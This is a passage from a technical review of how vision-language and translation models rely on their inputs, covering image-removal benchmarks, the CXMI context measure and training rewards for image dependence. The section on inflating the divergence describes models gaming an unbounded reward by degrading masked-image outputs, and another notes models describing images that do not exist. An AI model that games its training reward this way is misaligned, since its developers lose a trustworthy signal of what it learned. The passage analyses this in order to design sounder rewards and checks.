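Unlike the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), the Perceptual Score requires true labels, and it can miss changes that cancel out. CSS's two accuracies are consistent with between 0.6% and 34% of its yes-or-no answers changing. *SHAPE* (2022) identifies one way changes can cancel out, which is that images borrowed from questions with the same answer and those from questions with a different answer move the score in opposite directions.

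### Do current models use the image?

How much accuracy a model keeps without the image depends heavily on the questions. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) shuffled images and questions in 23 benchmarks and took a majority vote of three open models. Only four benchmarks required both the image and the question. On GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes, the models scored 26 points above chance with the right question and a random image. On some benchmarks designed to prevent answers from the text alone, models could often answer from the image without the right question.

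*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, often describing images that did not exist. Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If the 20% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores, it kept 57%. The paper also states that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them, but by its own counts Gemini-3-Pro is an exception. It scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

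One proposal for cleaning a benchmark is to remove every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. But three models guessing independently among five options would cause the filter to remove 49% of the questions even if every one required the image. The filter also tends to keep questions whose wording misleads the models. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than guessing.

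On other questions, models score much lower without images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. The models in *HumanVQA* (2026) scored 57–94% with images and 49–60% without. A single figure for how much a model uses images therefore means little unless the reader knows which benchmark it came from.

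Needing the image to answer correctly also differs from following what it shows. *Grounding on Request* (2026) edits a photograph so that the correct answer changes. In one test, even when told to rely on the image, the model Gemma-3-4B answered 33.6% of the questions correctly but followed the edit on only 15.0%. More than half of its correct answers would therefore have been wrong for a slightly different photograph.

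### Blank images, missing images and random answers

The choice of replacement can reverse the result for a large model as well as a small one. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose an action from a picture of a road. SmolVLM chose the same action 90% of the time when a grey rectangle replaced the picture, but only 10% of the time when there was no image. The grey rectangle is the better test of whether the model uses the picture of the road, because removing the image also changes the format of the input.

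Prompt wording can also affect accuracy. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. A researcher who prompts the model this way will underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

Large models also often sample their answers at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. In the road tests, two runs of Kimi K3 on the identical picture gave the same answer on only 21% of frames. Its 23% agreement between runs with and without the picture's content therefore does not show that it relies heavily on the image. For a model like this, a researcher first needs to measure how often repeated runs on the same input agree, or compare the model's probabilities instead of its sampled answers.

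### Surrounding sentences in translation

To translate "It always welcomes the misguided lamb" into German, a model has to know what "it" refers to. If the previous sentence was about the Church, the right pronoun is "sie", because "Kirche" is feminine. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, measure the use of such context by how much it raises the log probability of the correct translation. Their conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI) is

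$$\mathrm{CXMI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{q(y_i \mid x_i, C_i)}{q(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

where $x_i$ is a sentence, $C_i$ its context, $y_i$ the correct translation and $q$ the model's probability. The same model supplies both probabilities, having learned to translate with varying amounts of context, which avoids comparing two separately trained models.

With three invented sentences, the calculation is:

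| | Probability without context | Probability with context | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context settles a pronoun | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| Context is irrelevant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Context misleads the model | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.22 |
| **CXMI** | | | **0.39** |

CXMI is the average difference in log loss, so harmful use of the context lowers it. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extends CXMI to single sentences and words, which helps locate where context matters.

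In experiments with English and German, the first sentence of context raised CXMI the most, and further sentences added little. To increase the use of context, Fernandes and colleagues hid random words of the current sentence during training, each with a probability of 10% or 20%, and left the context intact, so the model had to get more of its information from the context. Dropping the channel in a concept-based model has the opposite aim, which is to reduce reliance on the channel.

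CXMI rose steadily with the share of hidden words, even though no words were hidden at test time. On a test of German pronouns, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.7% for a model that saw the previous translated sentence. A model without context got 43.0%. Accuracy rose much less, from 76.8% to 77.5%, for a model that had first trained on 82 million sentence pairs.

Overall translation quality is weaker evidence. Hiding 10% of words raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 26.6 to 27.4 for the smaller model with context. But it raised the score of a model without context by slightly more, from 26.4 to 27.3. Most of the first model's improvement must therefore have come from something other than context, probably reduced overfitting. For the extensively trained model, BLEU fell slightly, from 35.2 to 34.9.

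CXMI also rises when the model gets worse without context, so a higher score doesn't by itself mean better translations. If the first probability in the table fell from 0.10 to 0.05, CXMI would rise from 0.39 to 0.62, even though the probabilities with context stayed the same. Training on the difference itself rewards the model for getting worse without context, which hiding words doesn't do directly.

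### Rewarding a difference between two outputs

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 mistakes by a model that solves problems with diagrams, and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training made those with the correct final answer more likely. This procedure doesn't distinguish a solution based on the diagram from a lucky one based on the text.

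They therefore added a reward for depending on the image:

$$J = J_{\text{correct}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big).$$

Here $J_{\text{correct}}$ is the ordinary objective, $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, $o$ is the written solution, $q$ the question and $I$ the image. The masked image $I_{\text{mask}}$ has about 60% of its small square patches blacked out at random. The weight $\gamma$ is usually 0.01 or 0.02. The last term is of the same kind as the reliance penalty but has the opposite sign.

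With the image masked, the model recomputes the probability of each token in the existing solution rather than writing a new one. Once the solution contains "the angle is 50°", later steps can follow from that text even with the diagram masked. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a small fraction of tokens depend strongly on the image. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that whether a model needs direct access to the image depends on what visual information is already available in the context. A small divergence late in a solution therefore doesn't show that the answer is independent of the image.

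Wang and colleagues tested the reward on nine sets of problems, and average accuracy rose in every comparison:

| Average accuracy (%) in Wang and colleagues | Without the image reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| 7B, other training algorithm (DAPO) | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| 7B, DAPO with an entropy term in the baseline | 62.3 | 63.2 |
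| 7B, no penalty for moving away from the original model | 61.3 | 61.5 |

The 8-point gain in the third row is mostly due to a weak baseline, whose training collapsed. Adding a stabilising term to the baseline shrank the gain to 0.9 points. In the second row, about 60% of the gain came from a single counting test, where accuracy rose from 74% to 90%. In the last row, training omits a standard penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and the gain nearly disappears, though it remained about 3 points for the smaller model. The reward probably helps, especially with counting, but for the 7B model better-tuned ordinary training achieved most of the same improvement.

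### How a model can inflate the divergence

KL divergence has no upper limit. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.3 with the masked image. If all other tokens are grouped together as "wrong", the divergence is 0.79. If the masked probability falls to 0.0001, the divergence rises to 7.96, although the model reads the image no better than before. So the easiest way to earn the reward may be to make the model's predictions much worse when the image is masked.

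Wang and colleagues found that training failed when the reward was too strong. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3B model's average accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 47.9% without the reward. The 7B model collapsed at just 0.02 when training included no other restraint. Its solutions began sensibly and then filled with irrelevant words and numbers, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in a normal model. The collapse came sooner with a fully black image than with a partly masked one.

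*Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) argues that such gaming is self-defeating because the same network produces both outputs. Distorting the masked output would also damage the normal one, so the model would have to extract more information from the image instead. The collapsed models' normal outputs did get worse, as this argument predicts, but training still distorted the masked outputs because the growing divergence could outweigh the lost accuracy.

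Wang and colleagues noticed that the entropy of both outputs, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, rose as training collapsed, so they penalised it. Penalising only the masked output's entropy delayed the collapse, while penalising the normal output's entropy prevented it. Penalising both gave the best accuracy, 61.7%, compared with 61.1% for the normal output alone.

The entropy penalty stops the model from filling its solutions with random tokens, but it doesn't rule out a confidently wrong masked output. In the example, lowering the masked probability from 0.3 to 0.0001 reduces the entropy from 0.61 to 0.001, so that change would also lower the penalty. A bounded measure such as total variation limits the incentive more directly, since it would rise only from 0.6 to 0.9 in the same case. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) makes a similar argument for a bounded substitute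 when training a language model to move away from a policy that relies on memorised answers.

Another option is to block the gradient through the masked output, so that the reward no longer trains the model to make that output worse. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) blocks the gradient through the altered image in a related method for robots, which reduces the divergence for image changes that shouldn't affect the robot's movement and increases it for changes that should. Blocking the gradient would weaken the incentive for absurd masked outputs but might not remove the effect entirely, because the same weights produce both outputs.

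Huang and colleagues use the divergence to decide where the ordinary reward should have most effect, rather than rewarding the divergence itself. They train only on the 40% of tokens with the largest divergence and give more weight to solutions with a high average divergence. This discourages wrong solutions more strongly when their divergence is high. In their tests, average accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 55.3% for Wang and colleagues' method and 55.0% for the DAPO baseline. Training on a random 40% of tokens gave 54.8%, so the choice of tokens mattered.

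### Checking a reward and checking a penalty

A reliance penalty can also improve its own number without improving the model. It falls to zero if both predictions become equally bland, for example by giving every label its average frequency. In the following invented cases, the worst model has the most favourable gap between its two accuracies:

| | Accuracy with the input | Accuracy without it | Gap |
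|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewarding use of an image** | | | |
| Before | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| The model reads images better | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| The masked output becomes absurd | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| **Penalising use of a channel** | | | |
| Before | 85% | 60% | 25 |
| The model uses its concepts better | 84% | 82% | 2 |
| Both outputs become bland | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The two failures differ in whether the divergence still measures reliance. A bland model with zero divergence has stopped relying on its channel, and its only problem is poor predictions. A model with an absurd masked output may have a huge divergence but use the image no better than before. The penalty also can't fall below zero, whereas an unbounded reward can keep growing.

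Both methods need a separate check on accuracy with the input present. For a penalty, the researcher should also check log loss, since probabilities can flatten before any predicted label changes. For a reward, low accuracy on masked images isn't necessarily a fault, because declining to answer without an image is good behaviour. The researcher should check whether accuracy with the real image has risen and whether answers change appropriately when someone edits the image.

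Testing with a replacement that training didn't use also helps. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to refuse when the image doesn't support an answer. The models stopped making up answers for blank images, but still made up some when given a real image of the right kind from another question. They also sometimes refused when the image was valid. A model rewarded for reacting to black patches could likewise learn to recognise the patches, and testing it with an ordinary photograph from another question would reveal this.
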